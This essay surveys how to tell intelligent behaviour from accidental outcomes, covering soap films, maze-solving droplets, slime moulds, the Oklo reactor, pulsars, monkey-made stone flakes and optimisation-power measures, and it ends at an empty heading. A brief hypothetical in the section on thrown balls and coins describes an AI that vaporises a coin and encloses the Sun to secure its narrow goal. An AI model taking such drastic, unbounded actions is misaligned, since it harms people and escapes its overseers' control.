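# Choosing test objectives that tell intelligent behaviour from accidental outcomes

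## How an outcome can look intelligent without being so

In an intelligence test, the tester sets a task and treats success as evidence that whoever or whatever completed it is intelligent. The modern form dates from 1905, when the French psychologist Alfred Binet gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights. Researchers have since written tests for animals and machines. The tester always sees an outcome and infers something about the process that produced it. That inference is safe only if processes without intelligence would seldom have produced the same outcome.

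In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed a century of psychologists' definitions and drew from them a working definition, that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives signals back from them. The wide range matters because the older definitions stress learning and adaptation, which help only when an agent meets situations that nobody could fully anticipate.

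Intelligence covers many cases that no tester will observe, while a test records a few successes, often in a single setting. Legg and Hutter give two warnings about inferring intelligence from such successes. If offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might count as the most intelligent life on Earth. And a system with unlimited time can reach a result by trying a vast number of solutions, which takes little intelligence. Their companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007), adds the old objection that a machine could pass a conversation test by looking up its replies in an enormous table. The table would be impossibly large in practice, but the objection applies to any test that considers only outward behaviour. Such a test can make the likely unintelligent explanations improbable, but it cannot rule out every one.

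Here, an *objective* is the outcome a process must produce to pass a test, stated precisely enough to tell success from failure. An *accidental outcome* meets an objective even though nothing in the process aims at it. Such outcomes can be common. If the objective is "reach the valley floor", a boulder that rolls there every time still gets there by accident. The *baseline process* is the unintelligent process, such as random choice or gravity, with which the tester compares a success.

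### Luck, physical law and blind search

Unintelligent processes reach objectives mainly by luck, by physical law, or by blind search or selection. With luck, many outcomes were possible and the right one happened to occur. With physical law, the system would have ended up in that state anyway. A blind search tries candidates without using any understanding of the problem to choose among them. Selection keeps whichever candidates do better and varies those, without anticipating where the changes lead.

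Testers usually think of luck first, because they can easily address it by repeating the test. Suppose a maze has four routes to food, one of which is the shortest. A creature that picks at random has a 1 in 4 chance of taking the shortest route on any one run. Its chance of doing so five times in a row is 1 in 1,024 (1/4 to the fifth power), so luck is a poor explanation for five successes out of five.

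Repeated successes cannot rule out a physical law as the explanation. If a scent seeps out from the food and the creature's body slides towards wherever the scent is stronger, it will take the shortest route every time, whether it is tested five times or five hundred. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between the probability of success with intelligence and the probability without it. If an intelligent creature would succeed nearly every time, that ratio is about a thousand when the alternative is random choice. It is one when the alternative is the sliding body, so the successes provide no evidence of intelligence. Some researchers express the improbability of a result in bits and call it optimisation power, but the figure is meaningful only if they state the baseline.

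Blind search can produce a very unlikely outcome if it makes enough tries. If an outcome has a one-in-a-million chance on each independent try, the chance of at least one success is about 63 percent after a million tries and above 99.99 percent after ten million. An observer who sees a success but none of the failures will credit the process with great skill.

### Soap films that join pegs

If you dip two parallel glass plates with pegs between them into soapy water and lift them out, soap films stretch from peg to peg. From above, the films look like a network of straight lines, often with extra junctions where three films meet at 120 degrees. With few pegs, the network is usually the shortest one that joins all the pegs.

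That looks impressive because finding the shortest network, which mathematicians call a minimal Steiner tree, is NP-hard. Nobody knows a method whose running time stays within a fixed power of the number of pegs, and anyone who found one could also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. In *P=NP*, Bringsjord and Taylor (2004) used the films to argue that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Setting up the pegs takes a number of steps proportional to the number of points, and dipping and withdrawing the plates adds two more, so the physical process seems to solve a hard problem fast.

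In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) looked for an experiment showing that soap films sometimes miss the shortest network connecting a set of pegs. He found none, so he ran his own with two glass plates, copper rods and soapy water, using published layouts, mostly with three to seven pegs. The films usually formed the shortest network with three or four pegs but became unreliable with more. Dipping the same layout twice could produce two entirely different trees, and some trees left out a peg. Occasionally a triangular bubble appeared, which no Steiner tree can contain.

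The physics explains both the successes and the failures. Surface tension pulls a film towards less area, and between parallel plates less area means a shorter network. The film stops moving once any small change would make the network longer, even if a very different network would be shorter. Aaronson compares this with a rock that stays in a mountain crevice because it would have to roll up over the edge to reach lower ground.

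In *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films*, Dutta, Khastgir and Roy (2008) measured how far soap films can depart from the shortest network. They set six pins at the corners of a regular hexagon. With the distance between neighbouring pins as the unit, the shortest network has length 5 and follows five of the six sides. Pins 0.32 millimetres across produced three networks, with lengths of 5, 5.20 and 5.29. With 0.80-millimetre pins, the most common network was 5.36 long, about 7 percent over the minimum. With pins of 2.6 millimetres or more, networks without extra junctions were more likely to form. The way the experimenters drew the plates out of the solution also affected which networks formed.

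Pin thickness is not part of the mathematical problem, so anyone working on that problem would ignore it. A telling objective would therefore be to produce the shortest network for a layout with many tempting longer ones, then produce it again with thicker pins and a different dip. Size alone would be a weaker test, since many people would also fail with thirty pins. Computer programs that use the geometry of the problem find exact shortest networks for thousands of points without using pin thickness.

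### Droplets and slime moulds in mazes

Mazes have long been used to study animal minds, so it is striking when a drop of oil gets through one. In *Maze Solving by Chemotactic Droplets* (2010), Lagzi, Soh and colleagues placed a source of acid at one exit of a complex maze, and their droplets took the shortest path to it. According to the American Chemical Society's summary, *Oil droplets can navigate complex maze* (2010), acid from the exit creates a gradient along the corridors, with the most acid near the exit. The droplets also contain a weak acid, and the difference in acidity from one side of a droplet to the other sets up flows that push it towards the source. *Droplets*, a paper on droplets as models of simple cells, likens motion in an imposed gradient to a ball rolling down a hill. The droplet comes to rest at the state of lowest energy and stays there until someone supplies another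 gradient.

The result depends little on the particular maze. In the simulations of *Maze-solving by chemotaxis* (2010), a body that followed a chemical gradient took the shortest route whatever the maze's geometry. Mercury does the same in an electric field. In *Electric field assisted motion of a mercury droplet*, a droplet crossed a maze full of sulfuric acid at about 20 centimetres per second, and its speed did not depend on how complicated the channels were. This shows that the droplet was not working out the route, because something that had to do so would slow down as the number of wrong turnings grew.

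The spreading acid, rather than the droplet, searches the maze. Adamatzky (2016), in *Physical maze solvers. All twelve prototypes implement 1961 Lee algorithm*, reviewed twelve laboratory devices, including some that use electric current, fluids, crystals and living cells. He suggests that all of them work like a route-finding procedure from 1961. The procedure first labels every point of the maze with its distance from the destination, then starts at the entrance and moves each time to a lower label. In the droplet's maze, the acid does the labelling as it spreads down every corridor, including dead ends, and the droplet follows the labels. The experimenters set the destination by putting the acid at the exit.

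A maze whose walls let the chemical signal through can distinguish a gradient follower from something more capable. *“Self-Assisted” Amoeboid Navigation in Complex Environments* models a cell in such a maze. Because the attracting chemical diffuses straight through the barriers, the gradient in some places points into a corner or a dead end, and a cell that follows it exactly gets stuck. To get out, the cell must move in a direction that the signal does not favour. A droplet will therefore generally fail the objective of reaching the source in such a maze.

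The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is harder to classify. It is a single cell without nerves that can spread over hundreds of square centimetres as a network of tubes. Nakagaki and colleagues (2000), in *Intelligence*, reported that it can find the shortest connection between two points in a labyrinth. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes how the organism first filled the whole maze, with food at two points, then withdrew from the dead ends and longer routes until one tube remained. Nakagaki's team wrote that cellular materials could show "a primitive intelligence". But the mechanism is simple. Tubes thicken when they carry more flow and decay when they carry less, and the shortest connection can carry the most. The labyrinth also had only four possible solutions, so even a random pick would have had a fair chance of success.

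Later experiments tested the slime mould on harder problems. Reid and a colleague used a maze with more than 32,000 routes, where it often built longer networks than necessary. When they changed the maze after it had been solved once, the organism frequently withdrew completely, flowed back in and ended with a shortest path every time. Another experiment placed it behind a U-shaped barrier with food on the far side, so that heading straight for the food led into the trap. *Physarum* leaves slime wherever it goes and tends to avoid its own trail, which gives it a crude record of places already tried. When the researchers coated the whole dish in slime beforehand, which made the record useless, the organism navigated much less efficiently. The trail did not help in a complex labyrinth with long dead ends, because an organism that had taken a wrong turn could not quickly retrace its path. This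 behaviour is more than that of a ball rolling downhill, but the labyrinth experiment of 2000 could not have revealed it.

### The natural reactor at Oklo

About two billion years ago, rocks in Gabon formed a natural nuclear reactor. They had the right fuel in the right arrangement, a material that slowed the neutrons, and something that kept the reaction from dying out or running away. Before the 1950s, a physicist might well have called a reactor an unmistakable sign of engineering because it has to meet all of these conditions.

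The evidence turned up in 1972, when an analyst at a fuel plant in Pierrelatte, France, measured 0.7171 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in a uranium sample. Natural uranium contains 0.7202 percent, and the figure hardly varies between deposits. The French atomic energy commission traced the material to the Oklo mine, where parts of the ore held far less uranium-235 than that and contained the elements that fission leaves behind.

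Radioactive decay explains the fuel, because uranium-235 decays faster than the more common uranium-238 and so made up a larger share of uranium in the past. When the Oklo reactors ran, that share was above 3 percent, close to what engineers now make for power stations. Groundwater seeped into the rich ore and slowed the neutrons enough to split more atoms. The reaction heated the water and drove it off, the reaction stopped, the rock cooled, and water seeped back in. In 2004, the physicist Alex Meshik and colleagues worked out from xenon trapped in the minerals that the reactor ran for about half an hour at a time and then stopped for about two and a half hours. The cycle went on for hundreds of thousands of years.

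An engineer would recognise this as regulation, but no part of it was there to regulate anything. Ordinary physics made the outcome likely wherever ore that rich met groundwater. The chemist Paul Kuroda had worked out in 1956 that such natural reactors were possible in the distant past.

A better objective takes account of what rocks can do by themselves at the time. Today's natural uranium will not sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, however it is arranged. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first artificial reactor in 1942 using natural uranium inside a lattice of specially purified graphite, which no known geological process makes. Both Oklo and Chicago meet the objective "sustain a chain reaction", but only Chicago meets the objective "sustain a chain reaction with uranium of the present composition". The same objective can be a strong test in one era and a worthless one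 in another, because what rocks can do by themselves has changed.

### The first pulsar

Kuroda had described the Oklo process before anyone found it, but in 1967 radio astronomers at Cambridge detected a signal for which they had no ready natural explanation. Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student working under Antony Hewish, noticed a small irregular patch on the charts of a new telescope. It came back at the same position among the stars, which made interference from the ground less likely. A faster recording in November showed pulses 1.34 seconds apart, and the interval was steady to better than one part in ten million.

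No astronomical object then known pulsed that regularly, but transmitters do. The group gave the source the half-joking label LGM-1, for "little green men", and took the possibility seriously enough to test it. If the transmitter were on a planet orbiting a star, the pulses would arrive slightly closer together as the planet approached the Earth and slightly further apart as it receded. They looked for this pattern and found only the effect of the Earth's own motion. Then, shortly before Christmas, Bell found a second source like it elsewhere in the sky. A new class of star was easier to believe in than two unrelated civilisations signalling to the Earth in the same odd manner at the same time.

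Within a year or so, astronomers had agreed that a pulsar is a neutron star, the collapsed core of a larger star, which sweeps a beam of radio waves past the Earth as it spins. A neutron star has more mass than the Sun in a ball some twenty kilometres across, so its spin is very hard to slow. This inertia explains the regular pulses that had looked like design.

A steady beat was therefore a poor objective for a search for intelligent signals. A transmission confined to a band only a few hertz wide would be a better one, since known natural radio sources spread over much wider bands. A series of pulses that counted out the prime numbers would be better still. Both objectives still depend on knowing what natural sources can produce, and in 1967 the known sources did not yet include pulsars. Wolfram raises a more general doubt in *A New Kind of Science*. He thinks sophisticated computation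 is common in nature, and that people recognise it as intelligence only when its details resemble their own. If he is right, these objectives test for resemblance to human engineers, and an unfamiliar intelligence could fail all of them. That risk may be acceptable in a search that has to avoid false alarms.

### Stone flakes that monkeys make by accident

Archaeologists have to make the same kind of inference from broken stone. Sharp flakes struck from a larger core are the main evidence for the earliest stone technology. A well-placed blow leaves a smooth, shell-like break in fine-grained rock, called *conchoidal* fracture. For a long time, archaeologists took a set of flakes with this fracture as evidence of a human ancestor or a close relative.

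Proffitt, Luncz and colleagues (2016), in *Wild monkeys flake stone tools*, watched bearded capuchin monkeys in Brazil produce stone flakes. The monkeys break stones deliberately but make the flakes unintentionally. According to the University of Oxford's *Monkeys are seen making stone flakes so humans are ‘not unique’* (2016), they pound rounded quartzite cobbles against others embedded in a cliff, possibly to get at mineral dust or lichen, and the hammerstones shatter. Among the 111 broken stones the team examined, about half of the flakes showed conchoidal fracture. No monkey tried to cut or scrape anything with a flake.

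Unlike the soap and uranium cases, this one involves an animal pursuing a goal, but the goal is not to make sharp edges. Thousands of hard blows produce some sharp edges through fracture mechanics, whatever the blows were for.

*Flake production* (Proffitt, de Sousa Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) extends the finding to another species, the yellow-breasted capuchin. The study collected 357 pieces of stone from the monkeys' nut-cracking sites. By several technical measures, the collection fell within the range of early Acheulean assemblages, a technology that archaeologists usually associate with *Homo erectus*. One flake had further small flakes struck from its edge, and at a human site it would normally count as a deliberately shaped tool. Tool-like stones can also form without monkeys. Kent State University's *Researchers Suggest New Hypothesis for Hominin Invention of Stone Cutting Tools*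 describes some from Antarctica, where no toolmaker ever lived. The problem has practical importance at sites such as Pedra Furada in Brazil, close to where the capuchins live, whose disputed stones are mentioned in Scientific American's *Monkeys Make Stone “Tools”*.

"Make a sharp flake" is therefore a useless objective, and "make many sharp flakes" is not much better, because a high share of fragments needs support from other evidence before it can show purpose. Detached pieces make up 93 percent of the capuchin collection. At Namorotukunan, an early site in Kenya, sharp-edged flakes and fragments make up between 79 and 94 percent of the finds, and *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin* takes this as a sign that sharp edges were the purpose. The two figures do not measure the same thing, since the capuchin count includes debris and blunt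 chunks. The Kenyan site also has other evidence, as the relation between striking angles and other features of the stone suggests that its toolmakers understood how rock breaks.

The two kinds of record are best told apart by how the makers treated the stone. The capuchins' hammerstones do not differ in size or weight from the stones lying around, while hominins after about two million years ago chose fine-grained rock for flakes and harder igneous rock for hammers. On 77 percent of the capuchins' flaked stones, the scars run in one direction on one face. Makers of Oldowan tools, the oldest widespread stone technology, often turned the core and struck it from several sides. Proffitt and colleagues add that the more battering a collection shows, the more likely it is to have come from pounding rather than toolmaking. A fitting objective for an archaeologist would be to find flakes of selected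 rock, struck in a way that lets the core keep yielding flakes, together with bones that carry cut marks. Pounding nuts occasionally produces a flake that would pass as deliberate on its own, but is unlikely to produce the whole combination.

### The dispute over natural selection

Natural selection has produced eyes, wings and an immune system that copes with microbes it has never encountered. Most biologists and philosophers say the process is unintelligent, and if they are right, no other unintelligent process comes close. Offspring vary, some variants leave more descendants than others, and the population changes accordingly. Nothing in this process represents an eye before one exists. Richard Dawkins called it a blind watchmaker in his 1986 book of that name, and its products show its lack of foresight. In giraffes, the nerve to the voice box runs from the brain down to the chest and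 back up the neck, because it loops around an artery near the heart, as it did in ancestors with hardly any neck. An engineer would reroute the nerve, but selection can only keep small changes that do no harm at the time, so it gets stuck in the same way as a soap film or a rock in a crevice.

Those who count selection as a form of problem solving accept all of this but deny that it settles the question. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in 1960 that creative thought also works by blind variation and selective retention. People generate ideas without knowing which will succeed, and keep the ones that do. If mindless steps can add up to intelligence in a brain, then a process outside the brain can't be ruled out as intelligent just because its steps are mindless. The biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry made a more technical case in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). Selection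 changes how organisms develop as well as the organisms themselves, and this affects what sort of variants appear next. A lineage that has met related conditions many times can come to produce variants that suit new conditions of the same kind. Learning systems generalise from past examples in much the same way, also without foresight.

The disagreement is partly about what the word "intelligence" should cover. Legg and Hutter's working definition judges intelligence by results across many environments, and natural selection does well by that standard, since life has spread from deserts to deep-sea vents. But they also hold that intelligence lies in adapting as quickly as the problem allows, and selection does badly on speed. In an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988, twelve populations of bacteria lived in flasks containing citrate, a possible food that they could not use when oxygen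 was present. One population acquired the ability after about 31,500 generations, and the other eleven still lacked it twenty years into the experiment.

It also matters who set the objective. A lineage that survives counts as a success whatever it turned into, so survival is hardly a target that selection could miss in an informative way. Selection can hit a target that people supply. In 2006 NASA flew three small satellites with an antenna of oddly bent wire, whose shape came from a program that varied candidate designs and kept the ones that performed best. Engineers, not the program, had specified what the antenna must do.

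A tester has to decide where natural selection belongs in the comparison, but does not need to settle the dispute. For most tests of individual animals, selection belongs in the baseline. A spider's web is an excellent trap, but much of its design arose because spiders whose webs caught fewer flies left fewer young. To learn what an individual spider can do, the tester has to give it a problem that its ancestors never faced.

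## Measuring how likely success is without intelligence

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a number for how improbable a success would be if nothing had steered towards it. To calculate it, a tester needs a list of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. The tester counts the outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, including that one, and divides by the number of all outcomes. The negative base-2 logarithm of this fraction is the optimisation power in bits:

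optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a process that achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the fraction is 1/4 and the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that would have done at least as well, so a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits.

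The tester counts every outcome at least as good as the observed one because any single outcome from a long list is improbable. Every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had about 1 chance in 8 × 10^67 of occurring. For the same reason, the tester has to rank the possible outcomes before one occurs, or anyone could declare the observed outcome the best.

Scores for separate successes can be added only if an unintelligent creature would choose its route independently on each run. In that case, the creature in the four-route maze scores 2 bits each time it takes the shortest route, or 10 bits for five runs. If an unintelligent creature would instead pick its first route at random and then follow its own scent trail, it would take the shortest route all five times with probability 1/4, so the five successes together are worth only 2 bits.

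A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that a mechanical solver that always brings an eight-state puzzle to its best state scores 3 bits after one run and 6 bits after two, although the machine is no better than before. The reader suggested averaging over runs, which keeps the score at 3 bits. Yudkowsky had noticed something similar about Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose programmers did their work once while the machine had to search again in every game.

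### Choosing the baseline

A plain count treats all outcomes as equally likely, which is seldom true of physical processes. If a rock comes to rest in the second lowest of eight hollows on a hillside, and lower is better, counting gives a score of 2 bits because two of the eight outcomes are at least as good. But if loose rocks on this hill end up in the lowest hollow 60 percent of the time and in the second lowest 30 percent, the chance of doing at least as well is 90 percent, and the score falls to 0.15 bits.

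Yudkowsky's definition lets the tester weight outcomes by their probabilities in the absence of optimisation. These weights greatly affect the scores for the mazes. The slime mould's first labyrinth had four solutions, so finding the shortest scores 2 bits if every route is treated as equally likely. In the later maze, which had more than 32,000 routes, finding the shortest scores about 15 bits. An oil droplet that follows an acid gradient would get the same scores under equal weighting, but almost nothing against a baseline that includes gradient-following.

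Counting also fails when the list of outcomes has no natural end. One reader of the post gave the example of compressing the human genome into the shortest possible program. The tester could list all programs smaller than one gigabyte or all programs smaller than ten gigabytes. If only the shortest program counts as a success, using the longer list raises that program's score by about 72 billion bits, even though the task is no harder.

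A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that deciding where the probabilities should come from was the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and a sensible baseline has to reflect that. But anyone who can say how likely a taco is in each place has already worked out most of what makes the task easy or hard. Another commenter worried that the score depends on the observer's ignorance, because someone who understood a program completely would never be surprised by what it did. The reply was that the tester calculates how surprising the result would be if no optimiser were present. Understanding the program makes the result predictable, but it doesn't change how unlikely that result would have been without the program.

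A good baseline should also have the same resources as the test subject. In another comment on the 2008 post, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about many things that Einstein could not, though he is no cleverer than before. Most of this advantage disappears if the tester compares him with someone who has the same password and spends the money at random.

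Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimisation power. According to a summary of his follow-up post in *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a measure of intelligence has to divide optimisation power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system. Dividing by time is awkward, though. A comment in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* points out that bits per second would rise with clock speed, but running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent.

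### Correcting for the number of tries

The original formula has no term for the number of tries, which several readers thought was a serious omission. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. When this chance is small, it is close to *N* times *p*, so the tester can correct the score by subtracting log₂ *N*. For a million tries, the correction is 19.9 bits.

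Suppose a laboratory puts a thousand creatures through the four-route maze and reports on the one that took the shortest route five times running. On its own, that creature's record counts for 10 bits. But if all thousand chose at random, there was a 62 percent chance that at least one would manage it, so the record counts for only about 0.7 bits.

With enough tries, even elaborate structures appear by accident. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that turn on or off at each step depending on how many of their neighbours are on. If each cell in a square field of 10^60 by 10^60 cells is set on or off at random, a particular pattern of *n* cells has a 1 in 2^*n* chance of appearing at any given place. There are about 10^120 places, so the expected number of copies stays above one until *n* reaches about 398.

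That is almost the size of a 20 by 20 box. In a random field this large, a particular 20 by 20 pattern appears 0.39 times on average, while each 19 by 19 pattern should appear about 200 billion times. A 400-cell pattern scores 400 bits before the correction and about 1.4 bits after it.

In 1970 Conway offered a 50-dollar prize for a pattern that grows for ever, or for a proof that none exists. A team at MIT led by Bill Gosper won it with a "glider gun", a pattern that fits in a box of 36 by 9 cells and keeps firing small moving patterns across the grid. A glider gun on an otherwise empty grid is good evidence of a designer, but by the same calculation, the random field would start with about 3 × 10^22 glider guns that nobody had designed. The debris around them would soon wreck most of them.

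### Ten million identical bits

The best-known objection in the comments under the 2008 post compares two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million bits in which no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the ten million bits must form an MP3 file of a pleasant song. This task scores lower because many more strings qualify, but it is far harder than the first, which a beginner can solve with a few lines of code.

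Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because people see the solution at once. (He mistakenly called it the alternating-bits problem, but the score is the same because an alternating string can also start in just two ways.) Someone who submitted random strings to a checker that answered only yes or no would find it harder than the song. He thought that what people call impressive depends on how human minds search, and that a measure of impressiveness should be built on top of the simpler measure.

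This is a fair defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't help a tester much, because random strings are the wrong baseline for a process that can repeat itself. Nature produces uniform order all the time. A grain of salt forms when a puddle of seawater dries, yet it has enormous optimisation power if the baseline is atoms placed at random.

A better baseline for computers is a random short program. A program that prints the same bit ten million times might take a few hundred bits to write, and trying programs at random would find it far sooner than trying strings at random. The score then falls from ten million bits to a few hundred at most. A program that produces a pleasant song has to contain something about melody and the MP3 format, so it is longer and scores higher than the one that repeats a bit, as most people would expect.

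Another reader asked about the shape of the problem. If two landscapes are the same size, but one has a single hill and the other has many, a climber who always goes uphill will reach the highest point of the first and will usually get stuck on a lesser hill in the second. The two highest points score the same, because the formula depends only on how many places are at least as high. Yudkowsky answered that this was a question about effort, which depends on the search method. That is true, but a tester usually has particular unintelligent processes in mind, including the uphill climber, which gets stuck in the same way as the soap films.

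### The thrown ball and the vaporised coin

Physics has a principle that makes every moving object look like a perfect optimiser. Each path an object might take between two points in a fixed time has an action, which is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the journey. In simple cases the object takes the path with the least action.

A one-kilogram ball that leaves a hand and returns to it one second later rises about 1.2 metres, and its action is −4 joule-seconds. The action would have been 0 if the ball had stayed in the hand, or if it had followed a path of the same shape but twice as high. The ball takes the best of infinitely many possible paths, so a commenter asked whether the principle of least action is infinitely intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition.

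Yudkowsky's post offers a partial answer, which is that talk of goals becomes useful when people can predict the end of a process but not the steps on the way. A chess fan can be confident that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without being able to name a single move. If a coin always comes up heads, there is no reason to say that it wants to, because "the coin always comes up heads" is a complete description. Newton's laws give the ball's position at every moment, so a goal adds nothing to the prediction. With those laws as the baseline, its path is certain, and a certain outcome scores 0 bits.

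The opposite problem arises with an AI whose only goal is that a particular coin does not land heads on its next flip. In the commenter's story, the AI vaporises the coin, then builds a shell around the Sun to collect energy so that it can keep checking that the coin is gone. It still scores slightly less than 1 bit, because a coin left alone has about an even chance of not landing heads.

I think the formula's result is correct here, but the question is poorly chosen. Half of all ordinary flips meet this objective, so meeting it is almost no evidence about the AI, however hard the AI worked. An observer who wanted to know what the AI could do would look at the shell around the Sun.

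The bits also don't measure how valuable an outcome is. As *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out, an AI might find a solution that is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Building value into the formula is difficult because utilities, the numbers economists use for strength of preference, have no natural zero.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a score based on how far each outcome's utility is above the worst one's. The score depends on the share of the expected value, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If eight equally likely outcomes have utilities from 1 to 8, the second best scores 1.1 bits. Adding a ninth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability raises that score to 2.0 bits. The measure is not much use if an impossible outcome can change it. A pass/fail test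 avoids this problem because it doesn't need utilities.

### From a small probability to a likelihood ratio

Optimisation power is the logarithm of the probability that the baseline process does at least as well as the observed outcome. Yudkowsky wrote that the measure "plugs directly into Bayesian updating", the rule for revising beliefs from evidence. A commenter objected that the rule requires the likelihood ratio for the actual outcome alone, which compares the probability of that outcome with intelligence and without it. If every intelligent process were known to achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence against intelligence, even though the baseline process does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

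Suppose a creature in a maze with 1,024 routes takes the fourth-shortest. Four routes are at least that good, so the tail probability under random choice is 1/256 and the score is 8 bits. The tester is considering three explanations: random choice, a fair searcher that is equally likely to take any of the eight shortest routes, and an expert that takes the shortest route 97 percent of the time and otherwise picks at random from the rest.

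| Explanation | Chance of taking exactly the fourth-shortest route | Likelihood ratio against random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 in 1,024 | 1 |
| Fair searcher | 1 in 8 | 128 |
| Expert | about 1 in 34,000 | about 0.03 |

The same 8-bit result is strong evidence for the fair searcher over random choice and against the expert, but it does not by itself make the fair searcher probable. If the tester had ruled out the expert and had thought beforehand that random choice was a thousand times more likely than a fair searcher, the odds of a fair searcher would now be 128 to 1,000, a probability of about 11 percent.

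The two approaches agree much better when the tester announces a pass mark in advance and records only whether the creature passed. Suppose the objective is to take one of the four shortest routes. Random choice passes once in 256 tries, the fair searcher half the time and the expert 97 percent of the time, so a pass favours the fair searcher over random choice by 128 to 1 and the expert by about 248 to 1. The ratio can't exceed 256 to 1 for any explanation, because nothing can pass more than 100 percent of the time. Passing an objective worth 8 bits can multiply the odds of intelligence by at most 2^8, and passing one worth a single bit can at most double them.

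### Kosoy's comparison of behaviour with its goal

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure that deals with both the identical bits and the thrown ball. It applies to a *policy*, a complete rule for what to do after any history of actions and observations. Every policy is the best way of reaching some goal, so that alone can't make a policy goal-directed. For example, a rock's behaviour is the best way of reaching the goal "do exactly what this rock does".

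Kosoy rules out such goals by charging for their complexity. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least *g* if there is some goal and some set of beliefs about the world for which every policy that does as well satisfies

complexity of the policy ≥ complexity of the goal + complexity of the beliefs + *g*

The complexity of a goal or a policy is roughly the length, in bits, of the shortest program that specifies it. The complexity of beliefs is how far they depart from a neutral starting point that favours simple worlds. If a goal takes 500 bits to state, the beliefs take 1,500, and no program shorter than 10,000 bits does as well, then *g* is 8,000. For the rock, the contrived goal is about as complex as the policy, so *g* is about zero. The same is true of a program that prints ten million zeros, because "print only zeros" is equally short as an instruction and as a goal. The droplet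 in the maze should also score very low, since "move towards the stronger acid" is hardly longer than "reach the acid".

The condition covers every policy that does as well as the observed one, because otherwise a needlessly complicated way of doing something simple would count as intelligent. If the tester fixes the goal and the beliefs, *g* is essentially the 2008 measure, optimisation power, with whole policies as the outcomes and a baseline in which each extra bit of complexity halves a policy's probability.

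Penalizing program length alone leaves a loophole, because "try everything and do whatever works best" is a very short program. In one version of the measure, Kosoy therefore also penalizes running time and memory, both while the program is being prepared and while it acts. The time penalty is logarithmic, so a blind search through all strings of *n* bits adds about the same penalty as writing *n* bits of the answer into the program. This prevents a short program from scoring highly for outperforming its competitors when it relies on an enormous search.

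Nobody can use this as a practical test yet. No general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job, and a policy covers every possible situation, but a tester sees only a few. The comparison is still a good guide to choosing objectives. A tester should look for one that is short to state but that no short, fast program can achieve.

### Counting failures before the first success

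In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose the Survival Game, in which a subject keeps attempting a task until it succeeds. The score is the number of failures before that success, and fewer failures mean more intelligence. Because the number varies from one question to another, they look at its whole distribution, particularly at how quickly very long runs of failures become rare.

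Subjects fall into three levels, depending on how the distribution of their failure counts compares with a power law, in which the probability of *x* failures is proportional to 1/*x*^α. When α is 2 or less, long runs of failures are so common that the average number of failures is infinite, and the subject is at the Limited Level. When α is between 2 and 3, the average is finite but the variance is infinite. The subject is then at the Capable Level, where it can solve the task but remains unpredictable. When α is above 3, both are finite, and the subject is at the Autonomous Level, where it can reliably find solutions with a tolerable number of failures.

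Blind search fits this scheme only with an extra assumption. A monkey at a keyboard with a one-in-a-million chance of typing the right phrase on each try will fail 999,999 times on average. Both that average and the variance are finite, so the mathematics, taken literally, would put the monkey at the Autonomous Level. Zhan and colleagues avoid this by treating the effort of trying every possibility as infinite.

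That is reasonable for the works of Shakespeare, but less so when there are only a few candidates. The simplest task tested is recognising handwritten digits. There are ten digits, so no subject can fail more than nine times, and the level depends on the slope of a line through a few points. Still, the results are in a sensible order. A linear classifier was at the Limited Level, a simple neural network reached the Capable Level, and a network designed for images came close to the Autonomous Level.

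For harder tasks, the team usually counted how many possible answers a model ranked above a reference answer, instead of letting the model try repeatedly and checking each attempt. With language models, they gave the model the beginning of a text written by a person and counted the words it ranked as likelier than the word that actually came next. This method would count failures even for a model that was about to give a different but equally correct solution. The shortcut is valid only if the number of failures before one particular solution is proportional to the number before any solution, which the team says it has not verified.

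The shortcut probably explains why language models released in 2024, such as Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, did worse on primary-school arithmetic than on competition mathematics. In the arithmetic tests the model had to produce the final number, while in the competition tests it had to predict each word of a written solution, and many of those words are easy to guess. All the language models were mostly at the Limited Level. In early 2025 the team extrapolated from the trend across model sizes and calculated that a model would need 10^26 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to reach the Autonomous Level on general language tasks. Later models became far more capable with far fewer parameters than that.

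Counting failures works best when a checker can judge every attempt and the tester knows how many attempts blind search would take. For example, fifty failures before a success is a poor result if there are a hundred candidates, but an excellent one if there are a trillion.

### Comparing organisms with blind search

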